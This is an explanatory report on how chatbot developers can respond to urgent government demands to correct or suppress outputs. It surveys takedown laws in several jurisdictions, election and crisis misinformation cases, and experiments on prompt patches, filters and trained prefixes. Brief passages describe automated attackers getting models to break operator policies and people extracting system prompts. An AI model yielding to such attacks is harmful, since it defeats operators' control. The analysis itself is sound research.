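# How AI developers should respond to urgent government demands to change model outputs

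## Government demands and the parts of a chatbot that can be changed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and some of the answers are false, dangerous or unwelcome to a government. Officials sometimes treat such an answer like a social media post and demand that the company correct or remove it within days or even hours. How the company should respond depends partly on engineering, because several parts of a chatbot can produce or block an answer. It also depends on whether anyone can establish that the answer is wrong.

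In a hypothetical case, example A, a chatbot tells people on the morning of an election that polling stations close at 9 p.m., when they actually close at 8 p.m. The election authority writes to the chatbot's developer and asks for a correction by noon. Anyone can check the closing time, because the authority that runs the election publishes it. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of how AI products answer voters, makes the same point about registration deadlines.

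Estimates of how often such errors occur vary widely. States United found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in a second round early in 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 and judged 12% of the English answers outdated or inaccurate. One model twice gave November 4 as the date of an election on November 3. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) cites NPR figures showing that, in October, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. The choice of questions probably explains part of the variation. States United's second round covered common questions in three states, while de la Fuente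 and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

### Orders, informal pressure and what they ask for

The election authority's letter in example A may be a legal order or informal pressure. An order is a demand that a court or authority makes under a stated legal power. It normally identifies who issued it, what the company must do and by when, and the company can usually challenge it in court. Informal pressure is a request, warning or threat from officials who do not invoke a legal power to compel (Americans often call it jawboning). A good deal of it is harmless. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to log chatbots' errors and report them through developers' feedback channels. However, an official could use the same channel to ask the company to remove an embarrassing answer. If the company agreed, there might be no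 document to contest, and the removal would formally be the company's own choice.

Demands also differ in the type of change they involve. A correction makes the model give different or additional information, such as a closing time of 8 p.m. instead of 9 p.m. Suppression makes the model refuse to answer or omit something, so the voter gets no closing time. Withdrawal means switching off a model or service for everyone or for some users, such as all those in one country. In example A, a correction serves voters best, but people in a hurry may prefer suppression because nobody has to agree on the right answer first.

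Two cases from 2026 show how suppression appears to users. The US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site on September 29, and its early answers contradicted President Donald Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Two days later, The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot had stopped addressing certain political questions. The government ran this chatbot itself, and the reason for the change remains a matter of speculation. Around February 2, States United's researchers saw Google's AI search summaries begin to replace written answers to election questions with bare lists of links. This removed any wrong sentences, but also the advice to consult the state's election site, which 55.6% of the earlier answers had contained.

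### From question to answer

The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company that runs a product built on the model is the operator. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT. Many other businesses build products on models they do not own, which their software connects to through an application programming interface (API).

Suppose a voter in example A types "When do the polls close tonight?" The operator's software places a system prompt before the voter's question. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, for example on tone or on topics to avoid, and the operator can add the correct closing time to it without changing the model. But the addition reaches only the products that use that prompt. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that a model's API may not have the same system prompts, filters and election safeguards as the consumer app. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking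 charity, showed OpenAI and Google errors it had found through APIs, both companies stressed that developer access differs from their consumer products.

Many chatbots use a search tool to fetch web pages or database entries, which the software adds to the text the model works from. Whoever runs the search tool can apply a retrieval override, which means forcing a particular document into that text, ranking others lower, or blocking them. Publishers also have some influence. For example, an election authority changes what the tool can find when it updates its website.

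Chatbots depend heavily on retrieval for recent facts. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. In one comparison, turning off web search lowered accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Over 70% of all errors came from fetching the wrong source or failing to fetch a relevant one. Poor sources can also mislead several chatbots at once. In the election tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched ballot signature. The researchers attribute this to a shared lack of easily found, current information.

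The model uses its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to generate an answer from the question, the system prompt and any fetched pages. If no search took place, an old closing time may come from the weights. Only someone who has the weights can change them directly, which means the developer or, if the developer has published them, anyone with a copy. One way to change them is fine-tuning, which is further training. Knowledge editing changes how a model answers about one fact without general retraining, although some methods called knowledge editing only add text to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material.

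An output filter may check the exchange before the voter sees anything. It is a separate rule or classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that blocks or replaces a request or an answer. The operator usually controls it, and a developer may run another across its API. A rule against any answer that contains both "polls" and "9 p.m." would stop the error in example A, but also the correct answer for a city whose polls do close at nine. Any such effect on answers outside the target of a fix is a collateral change. Over-compliance is removing or blocking more than the law or the order requires, as the operator would do by blocking every question about the election when the authority had objected to a single closing time.

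Finally, the voter can get the answer only if the service is open to them. The operator can close accounts, block a country or shut the product down, and the developer can cut off an operator's access to the API. None of these steps changes the model, which may still give the same answer to anyone who has access.

### Stored posts and generated answers

Legislators wrote most takedown laws for content such as social network posts, not for chatbots. A post is stored on a server at a particular address, which an authority can cite when it demands removal. The host can then delete the post, and anyone can load the page to check that it is gone. If a court later finds the deletion wrongful, the host can often restore the post.

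A language model composes the false closing time anew for each user, in words that vary with the question, so there is no single stored sentence to remove, and deleting one conversation leaves the cause in place. It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it if they can verify the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about this rule directly, ten of twelve answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers. Nine of them mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine also mentioned the signature check. An official who tested the chatbots with only the direct question would not have seen how often they left it out.

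The problem grows with the number of languages and products. In the same tests, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every model gave an outdated answer to a Pennsylvania question about mistakes on mail ballots in at least one of the two languages. Full Fact asked three of Google's Gemini models about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission. After Full Fact published an article exposing the image, one model answered correctly and the other two still called it real. An order that named only "Gemini" would not specify which of these models Google had to fix.

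Blocking a source does not ensure that a chatbot stops repeating its claims either. In March 2025, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to The Decoder, the chatbot began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK instead.

Some products partly fit the older laws. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public posts on the social network X. Each post has its own address, so a takedown notice can remove it, but the notice does not change Grok's later replies. Open-weight models fit these laws least. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and people run copies on their own machines with whatever prompts and filters they like. The developer can release a corrected version and fix any service it hosts, but it cannot recall the copies that other people already hold,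 even if ordered to.

### Errors during live crises

These difficulties would matter less if companies always had weeks to work on them. In example A, a correction that arrives the next morning helps nobody. Attacks and wars create similar time limits, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute has collected cases from them. Its February 2026 report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, draws on existing studies, interviews with 25 experts and a simulated security incident (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The report identifies at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role. That total includes crises involving deepfakes and networks of fake accounts, so it is not a count of chatbot errors.

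CETaS researcher Sam Stockwell explains in *Riot Starter* (2026) that a model's training data may contain nothing about an event that is still unfolding, so the chatbot has to rely on the internet. Reliable information is scarce at that stage, and the chatbot may present rumours and viral posts in an authoritative tone.

After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, Grok named an innocent person as the gunman and cited CNN and the New York Times as its sources. Grok's posts described him as a registered Democrat from Utah. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reported that he was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, and that thousands of social media posts labelled him the culprit. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before the real name became public. Grok later posted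 a correction, but by then the wrong name and face were already circulating on X.

Other AI products also gave false information about the shooting that week. One of Google's AI summaries wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the man the FBI was looking for. The false statement was gone by the next morning, but it is unclear whether Google's staff intervened or newer web pages changed the result. The AI search company Perplexity had a bot on X that called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario", and the company later removed the bot from X.

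War footage has caused similar problems. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Grok misidentified old video from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. It also said a burning building in Nepal was "likely" to show Pakistan's military response, according to Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025). A month later, during the war between Israel and Iran, Grok called AI-generated videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities genuine. Stockwell (2025) notes in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, that this added to civilians' uncertainty as they tried to find out which areas were safe.

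These cases show that chatbots made errors at bad moments, but they are weaker evidence of the harm that followed. Stockwell presents military escalation and attacks on wrongly accused people as risks, not as events that a chatbot has already caused. The examples also come largely from one chatbot in 2025. When Suzgun and colleagues tested Grok 4 in February 2026, it answered 95% of their questions about same-day news correctly. But models that scored 88–96% on well-formed questions scored only 19–70% when the questions contained a subtle false premise, and people in a crisis are likely to ask such questions. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026, several of them about the war with Iran. In one case, Grok stopped giving a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, after Full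 Fact had debunked a related claim, but then stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

### A figure that nobody can quickly check

Governments can hold the facts that would stop a rumour. After the murder of three girls in the English town of Southport in 2024, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of factual information about the suspect's identity had allowed misinformation to grow. Officials may also spread misleading material themselves. Stockwell's submission records that in June 2025 Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video of the bombing of Iran's Evin prison. The video appeared to show a precise strike on the gates, but the real attack killed civilians. Iran's supreme leader posted an AI-generated image of missile strikes that drew more than 6 million views.

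In Example B, also invented, a chatbot tells users that 140 civilians died in an air strike on a town, a figure it drew from news reports. The government that carried out the strike says the figure is false and that 12 civilians died. It gives the developer six hours to stop the chatbot from repeating the higher number, which it says could set off riots. Journalists who have spoken to hospitals and families dispute the government's account.

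Both demands cite a false answer, a public danger and a deadline. The authority in example A sets the closing time that it asks the developer to state, while the government in example B has an interest in a low count and does not decide what the true count is. The reporters could also be wrong, since early casualty figures often change. A developer cannot establish the true count in six hours. It could have the chatbot give both numbers and name the source of each, which would be a correction that adds information, but the government has demanded that the higher number be removed.

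## The laws behind urgent demands and the deadlines they set

The government in example B gave the developer six hours. That deadline has legal force only if a statute backs it, and statutes vary widely in what they cover. Some set deadlines as short as one hour, but few clearly cover text that a model generates.

### India's three-hour rule

India has one of the shortest deadlines for general orders. Since 20 February 2026, online intermediaries have had to act on a government or court order within three hours of receiving it, down from 36, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) lists an even shorter limit of two hours for intimate images and morphed pictures of a person. The two hours start when the person shown complains,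 so no official needs to be involved.

An order must be based on a law that prohibits the information. Such a law may protect interests such as public order, state security and friendly relations with other countries. A government that expects riots over a casualty figure would probably cite public order. Amendments in force since 15 November 2025 were meant to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable", in the words of Digital India, a government programme. Only senior officials can now issue orders, and they must state the legal basis and the exact location of the material. A higher-ranking official reviews the orders every month. A company can go to a High Court, but it is unlikely to get a ruling within three hours.

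A company that misses the deadline risks losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. It is unclear what that threat means for a chatbot. Indian law defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), and a developer whose model writes the answer may not be acting on anyone else's behalf. The developer could therefore argue that the three-hour rule does not apply to it, but it would then give up the safe harbour too. The 2026 rules define synthetic content as audio and visual material only, so the new labelling duties do not cover written answers.

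### One hour for terrorist content

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online allows a designated authority in any member state to order a hosting service to remove material, or block it throughout the Union, within one hour. These orders can cover only material that incites, solicits or threatens terrorist offences, or gives instructions for committing them. Journalism, research, art and education are exempt. A disputed casualty count would not qualify, even if the government called it dangerous.

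The regulation sets formal requirements for orders with this short deadline. The authority must identify itself, sign and time-stamp the order, give reasons, cite an exact web address and explain how to appeal. If a company has never received such an order from that authority, the authority must send it information about the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency. The one-hour period does not run while the order contains obvious errors or lacks information the company needs, or while compliance is impossible for "objectively justifiable technical or operational reasons".

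A removal order is reviewed after the company has removed the material. If the order comes from another member state, the company or the user has 48 hours to ask the authority in the company's home state to examine it. That authority must decide within 72 hours of the request. If it finds that the order infringes the regulation or fundamental rights, the order lapses and the company must restore the material, which it has to keep for six months. Users can also challenge an order in national courts, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Regulation on addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online enters into force* (2021) notes.

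The regulation applies to services that store information at a user's request and make it available to the public. An answer in a private chat does not fit, because the model composes it and one person reads it. Grok's public posts on X come closer. If an authority sent an order to a chatbot developer, the two might well disagree about whether the technical exception applies, because the developer cannot retrain a model in an hour but may be able to switch on an output filter.

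In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down a national law with a similar deadline. The law would have given hosts one hour to remove terrorist content or child sexual abuse material after a notice from the administration, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. The Council accepted the aim but found the restriction on free expression disproportionate. The administration alone decided what was illegal, an appeal did not suspend the duty to remove, and one hour left the host no time to obtain a judge's decision before complying. The Council also rejected a second duty in the same law, to remove other clearly illegal content within 24 hours of a user's complaint, partly because the penalties would encourage companies to delete lawful posts.

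Two years later, the Council upheld the French law that applies the EU's one-hour rule. This time the authority had to give reasons for its order, and a court could rule on it within 72 hours. The deadline was the same, so the court review probably explains much of why the Council ruled differently.

### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law on online services, sets no deadline in hours. Under Article 9 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), an order against "specific items of illegal content" must include, among other things, reasons, a way to locate the material and information about appeals. The order can cover no more territory than strictly necessary. The company must report without undue delay whether and when it acted. But both the power to issue the order and the rule that makes the content illegal must come from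 other EU or national law. The false closing time in example A is an error that may not break any law, in which case the election authority would have nothing to enforce.

Article 36 of the DSA sets separate rules for crises, which it defines as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it, but only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The Commission sets a "reasonable period" for these steps and must publish its decision. The required actions can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more.

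Article 36 leaves the choice of measures to the company, unlike an order to remove a sentence. A developer told to reduce false reports about an attack could, for example, add a warning or move reliable sources up in its search results. If that did not work, the Commission could ask it to reconsider. EU courts can review the Commission's decision.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' queries by searching the web, among other things. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, pointed out that the DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", which helped ChatGPT fit the definition. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a legal analysis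 from January, had argued for combining the search engine and platform categories.

The duties begin in January 2027, so the Commission cannot yet use Article 36 against ChatGPT. It is also unclear how much of the product the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The voter's question in example A is also hard to classify, because it looks like a search if ChatGPT consults the web but less like one if the model answers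 from its weights.

A company that ignored the Commission could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but not quickly. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation, estimates that DSA investigations take 18 to 24 months and concludes that enforcement cannot serve as a rapid response.

### Correction notices in Singapore

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA) lets any minister have a direction issued against a false statement of fact if the minister considers this to be in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is even partly misleading. The public interest includes preventing influence on an election and "a diminution of public confidence" in the government. The government in example B could use the last ground, and it would then be ruling on its own casualty figures.

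The usual tool is a Correction Direction, which requires the person who communicated the statement to publish a notice alongside it but allows the statement to stay up. According to the POFMA Office, a Targeted Correction Direction goes to an internet intermediary, which must show the notice to everyone in Singapore who accesses the falsehood through its service. Ministers can also order a person to stop communicating a statement, or order an intermediary to block it. Each direction states its own deadline.

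A recipient who wants to challenge a direction must first ask the minister to cancel it. In January 2020, the news site The Online Citizen asked for the cancellation of a direction about prison executions, and the minister refused two days after the direction was issued, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Rejection of Application by "The Online Citizen" to Cancel Correction Direction* (2020). After a refusal, the recipient can appeal to the High Court but must normally obey the direction in the meantime. The court can set a direction aside if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, if the recipient did not communicate it, or if compliance is not technically possible. The court does not decide for itself whether the direction was in the public interest, which matters because critics accuse ministers of using the Act against political opponents.

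POFMA probably covers chatbots because its terms are broad, although it was not written for them. A statement is communicated in Singapore as soon as one user there can see it through the internet. The definition of an intermediary refers to third-party material and indexes of search results, so a minister would probably treat the developer as the speaker and use an ordinary Correction Direction. The operator could show a notice without changing the model, but attaching it to every rewording of the false claim would be harder.

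### China's duty to retrain

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) clearly cover generated answers. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of generated content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must "promptly" stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and report to the authorities. It must also make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training".

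China's generative AI rules are the only ones described here that mention training as a means of correction. Providers must both stop the content and correct the model, and the second takes much longer because a filter can stop an answer long before further training changes the weights. In an April 2023 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China allowed for this by proposing to give providers three months to use such training to prevent the same content from recurring. The final text doesn't specify a number of days or months.

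Article 4 sets broad grounds, prohibiting incitement, extremism, content that harms "the nation's image", and "fake and harmful information". Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators order a correction within a set period and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services based abroad, Article 20 provides for technical measures, which in practice can mean blocking. The Measures contain no appeal procedure for providers, so a company has to rely on China's general administrative law.

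### What US officials can demand

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 is the main federal takedown law in the United States. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, explains that a person shown in an intimate image published without consent can request its removal without going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The Act covers AI-generated images as well as real ones, but it applies mainly to platforms for user content and does not cover a chatbot's written answers. It also gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the removal.

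The First Amendment's protection of free speech would make it very hard for a US authority to order the deletion of a disputed casualty figure. Informal pressure is therefore especially important in the US, and the Supreme Court has limited it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. In its notices, the commission thanked the distributors for their cooperation and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what had happened to the books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission could not ban anything itself.

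The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and offered leniency on unrelated violations in return. The justices ruled unanimously that this would be unlawful coercion if proved. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress views they dislike. Courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, any mention of consequences, and whether the company perceived a threat.

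Such a claim can be difficult to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure was unlawful. The plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions, or that they were likely to face more restrictions in the future. Chatbot users would probably find this even harder because, unlike people whose posts disappear, they may not know that anything was removed. The developer would have a stronger claim but little reason to sue if it had chosen to comply.

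Federal policy on "truthful" and "woke" outputs works mainly through government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025. A second order, also in December 2025, made state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" a target for federal challenge. These orders create a commercial incentive, because a developer could lose a contract over a model's answers, but they do not give officials the power to demand that a public chatbot change an answer by a deadline. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 did not create that power. According to Perez, it does not specify who may order a deployment halted, and Congress has not created such a power either.

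### Whose speech is an answer?

Many of these rules treat a company that hosts other people's statements differently from one that speaks for itself. Safe harbours protect hosts, but if a chatbot's answer is the company's own speech, the company can be directly liable for it, and a court can order the company not to repeat it. But a law limited to user content may then not apply, and in the United States the company may have a stronger claim to constitutional protection. That claim is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

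The Commission's choice of category for ChatGPT involved the same question. The Next Web argues that designating it a platform would have implied that the model's output is third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Politico that ChatGPT combines the functions of a search engine, a platform and something closer to a publisher.

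German courts have started to treat automated statements as those of the company that publishes them. In February 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel held the operator of a business-information website liable after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets, even though no human had been involved. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg applied similar reasoning to a language model. Grok's account on X had posted a claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, although the group relies on donations. The court issued an interim injunction against xAI, reasoning that the company had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it through that account.

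Also in September 2025, however, the Regional Court of Frankfurt refused to order Google to withdraw an AI summary about a medical procedure. A doctors' association had brought the case under competition law, and the court found that the summary was not false when read as a whole. All three decisions came from lower courts, two of them in interim proceedings, so they do not settle the law. A public post from a branded account is also easier to attribute to a company than an answer in a private chat.

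German injunctions generally cover rewordings that keep the core of the forbidden claim. To comply with the Hamburg injunction, xAI must therefore keep Grok from making the claim again in any wording.

### Perez's survey of powers to stop AI

Laws written for AI do little to fill the gaps in the takedown laws. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements for stopping a system or service in only seven. Two are Chinese, two are Korean, and the others come from the EU, California and Vietnam. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep or when the service may resume. Perez does not present the survey as exhaustive. It leaves out laws that only prohibit a type of output, which excludes most of the takedown rules above.

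Most of the seven are better suited to withdrawing a model than to correcting its outputs. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Korean agencies can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Both powers are too drastic for correcting an error such as a wrong closing time. Governments can also use laws that aren't specific to AI, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

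Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had two language models from Anthropic and OpenAI classify each one independently. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were companies' own decisions, the most common type. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41.

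In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez attributes its absence to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126. For informational harms such as misinformation and defamation, the share attributed to missing authority was 83%.

These figures depend partly on judgment. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. More importantly, he classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap by convention, and he acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. The database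 contains only reported incidents, so the 80% is not an estimate for AI systems in general.

The study's definition of a stop excludes later patches and the withdrawal of a product after the harm is complete. If a developer corrected a chatbot's false answer the next morning, the case could still appear among the 972. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often or how quickly companies correct their models.

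### Deadlines compared

For each rule, the table shows who can trigger a deadline and how long the company then has to respond. The last column is a judgement about how the rule applies to a chatbot's written answers. In most cases, no court has tested that question.

| Rule | Who can trigger it | Deadline | Review | Covers generated text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, official orders | Senior officials or a court | 3 hours | Monthly official review; High Court | Unclear |
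| India, intimate and morphed images | The person shown | 2 hours | Government-appointed appeal committee | Unlikely |
| EU, terrorist content | Designated national authorities | 1 hour | Scrutiny of cross-border orders within 72 hours; national courts | Unlikely in private chats |
| EU, DSA Article 9 | National courts or authorities | None fixed in the DSA | As national law provides | Unclear |
| EU, DSA Article 36 | European Commission, on the board's recommendation | "Reasonable period" set in the decision | EU courts | ChatGPT's search function from January 2027; chat unclear |
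| China, generative AI measures | The provider's own discovery, or regulators | "Promptly", or a period that regulators set | General administrative law | Yes |
| Singapore, POFMA | Any minister | Stated in each direction | The minister, then the High Court | Probably |
| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown | 48 hours | No appeal for the poster in the Act | No |

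## Experiments on prompts, retrieval and filters

A company with only hours to respond will usually look first at the parts of a chatbot it can modify without changing the model's weights. It can add a sentence to the system prompt, control which documents the model receives, or block answers with an output filter. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how well these methods work in general, but few experiments involve facts as contested as the casualty figure in example B.

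### Three tests of a fix

Research on knowledge editing offers three tests of a fix that also suit prompts and filters. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call them reliability, generality and specificity in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Other researchers call them edit success, portability and locality.

A fix is reliable if the chatbot gives the new answer to the exact question that caused the problem. In example A, it should now answer "When do the polls close tonight?" with 8 p.m. A fix is general if it also works for rewordings and for questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact. A voter who asks "Can I still vote at half past eight?" should be told no. A fix is specific if answers to unrelated questions stay the same. For a neighbouring city whose polls close at 9 p.m., the chatbot should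 still say 9 p.m.

Researchers usually score each test as the percentage of questions that the model passes. For specificity, they compare the fixed model's answers to unrelated questions with the original model's answers. If f is the original model and f* is the fixed one, an unrelated question q passes when f*(q) = f(q). Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* that the answer only has to be unchanged, not correct. A high specificity score therefore shows that a fix left most unrelated answers unchanged, even if some of them are wrong.

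The same tests work for suppression, where the desired result is a refusal or an omission. Generality is harder to achieve for suppression because users can ask for the same information in many ways. A user who asks "Did more than a hundred civilians die?" is asking about the disputed figure in example B without mentioning it.

### Adding a sentence to the system prompt

In example A, the operator could add a sentence such as "Polling stations in [city] close at 8 p.m. on [date]". Without the city and date, the model might give 8 p.m. to voters elsewhere or repeat it at the next election. The change can take effect with the next message, and the operator can delete the sentence the next day.

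Models don't always follow such instructions, and tend to follow them less as a conversation grows longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on simulated 50-turn conversations. When the user set one rule at the start, such as avoiding pronouns, the share of answers that obeyed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. The drop was 38% when the user set three rules at once, and 63% when the user added them one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the drop with a single rule was at most 12%.

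These rules came from users, not from a system prompt, and they concerned style and format. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark that combines many constraints over several turns, 14 models met every constraint on an average of only 25.1% of the automatically checkable tasks, but they followed instructions about meaning far more often than instructions about format. A one-sentence instruction about a closing time should therefore be easier to follow than these averages imply.

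A model can break an instruction that it can still repeat, according to *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), so forgetting may not explain the failure. An operator therefore can't verify a patch by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions. The operator has to ask the questions that voters would ask, including late in a long conversation. Repeating the correction close to the user's latest message may also help. In tests by Canaverde and colleagues, accuracy returned to about its initial level whenever the user replaced an old rule with a new one.

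The language of an instruction also affects how reliably models follow it. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested four models with instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Anthropic's Haiku always followed one instruction in English and never in Mandarin. It followed another 50% of the time in English and 100% in Mandarin, apparently because the translation had added bold type. Many operators would write an urgent patch only in English. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that English system prompts led to slightly lower accuracy and consistency on average than prompts in the user's language, but they used general instructions and three fairly small open models. A patch for a city with many Spanish-speaking voters would still need a separate test in Spanish.

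Changing a prompt can also have unintended effects. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models that process both images and text, using system messages with extra constraints. Accuracy on the underlying tasks fell by 30–70%, and Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped from 83.1 to 52.4. Some of the messages conflicted with what the user wanted, so a single factual sentence should reduce accuracy much less. But a company that adds a sentence for every government demand could end up with a long list of conflicting rules.

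A system prompt is less suitable for the demand in example B. The operator would have to write something like "Do not say that 140 civilians died", and models are not very good at holding back when told to. They scored only 49.8–64.8% on tests of what *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) calls action suppression. Users who suspect censorship may also try to get around the rule. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) found that models rarely broke an operator's custom policies in ordinary conversations, but did so much more often when an automated attacker planned the conversation. The instruction may also leak, since people have reverse-engineered and published the system prompts of several OpenAI models. An instruction to give both casualty figures and name their sources would be easier to follow and less embarrassing if it leaked.

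### Patching a model with a trained prefix

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that falls between a written prompt and a change to the weights. A language model converts each piece of text, called a token, into a list of numbers before processing it. The method places 50 more of these lists, called "virtual tokens", before the user's text. The virtual tokens do not correspond to any words, and training adjusts them without changing the model's weights.

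Training the prefix requires a reference model that already behaves better than the original. In the first stage, the developer trains the prefix to make the original model imitate the reference model's answers. In the second, the developer pairs an answer from the reference model with a worse one from the original model and trains the prefix to make the better answer more likely. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the prefix added only 0.003% to the number of parameters.

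After 1.7 hours of training, the prefix reduced the model's toxicity score by 69%. A written instruction to "Generate safe responses" helped only a little in similar tests. An adapter, a set of extra trained weights inside the model, reduced the score by 73%, but it took 2.3 hours to train and used about 200 times as many parameters. These times exclude collecting examples and checking the result. A developer could perhaps meet India's three-hour deadline this way if everything were ready in advance, but not a one-hour deadline.

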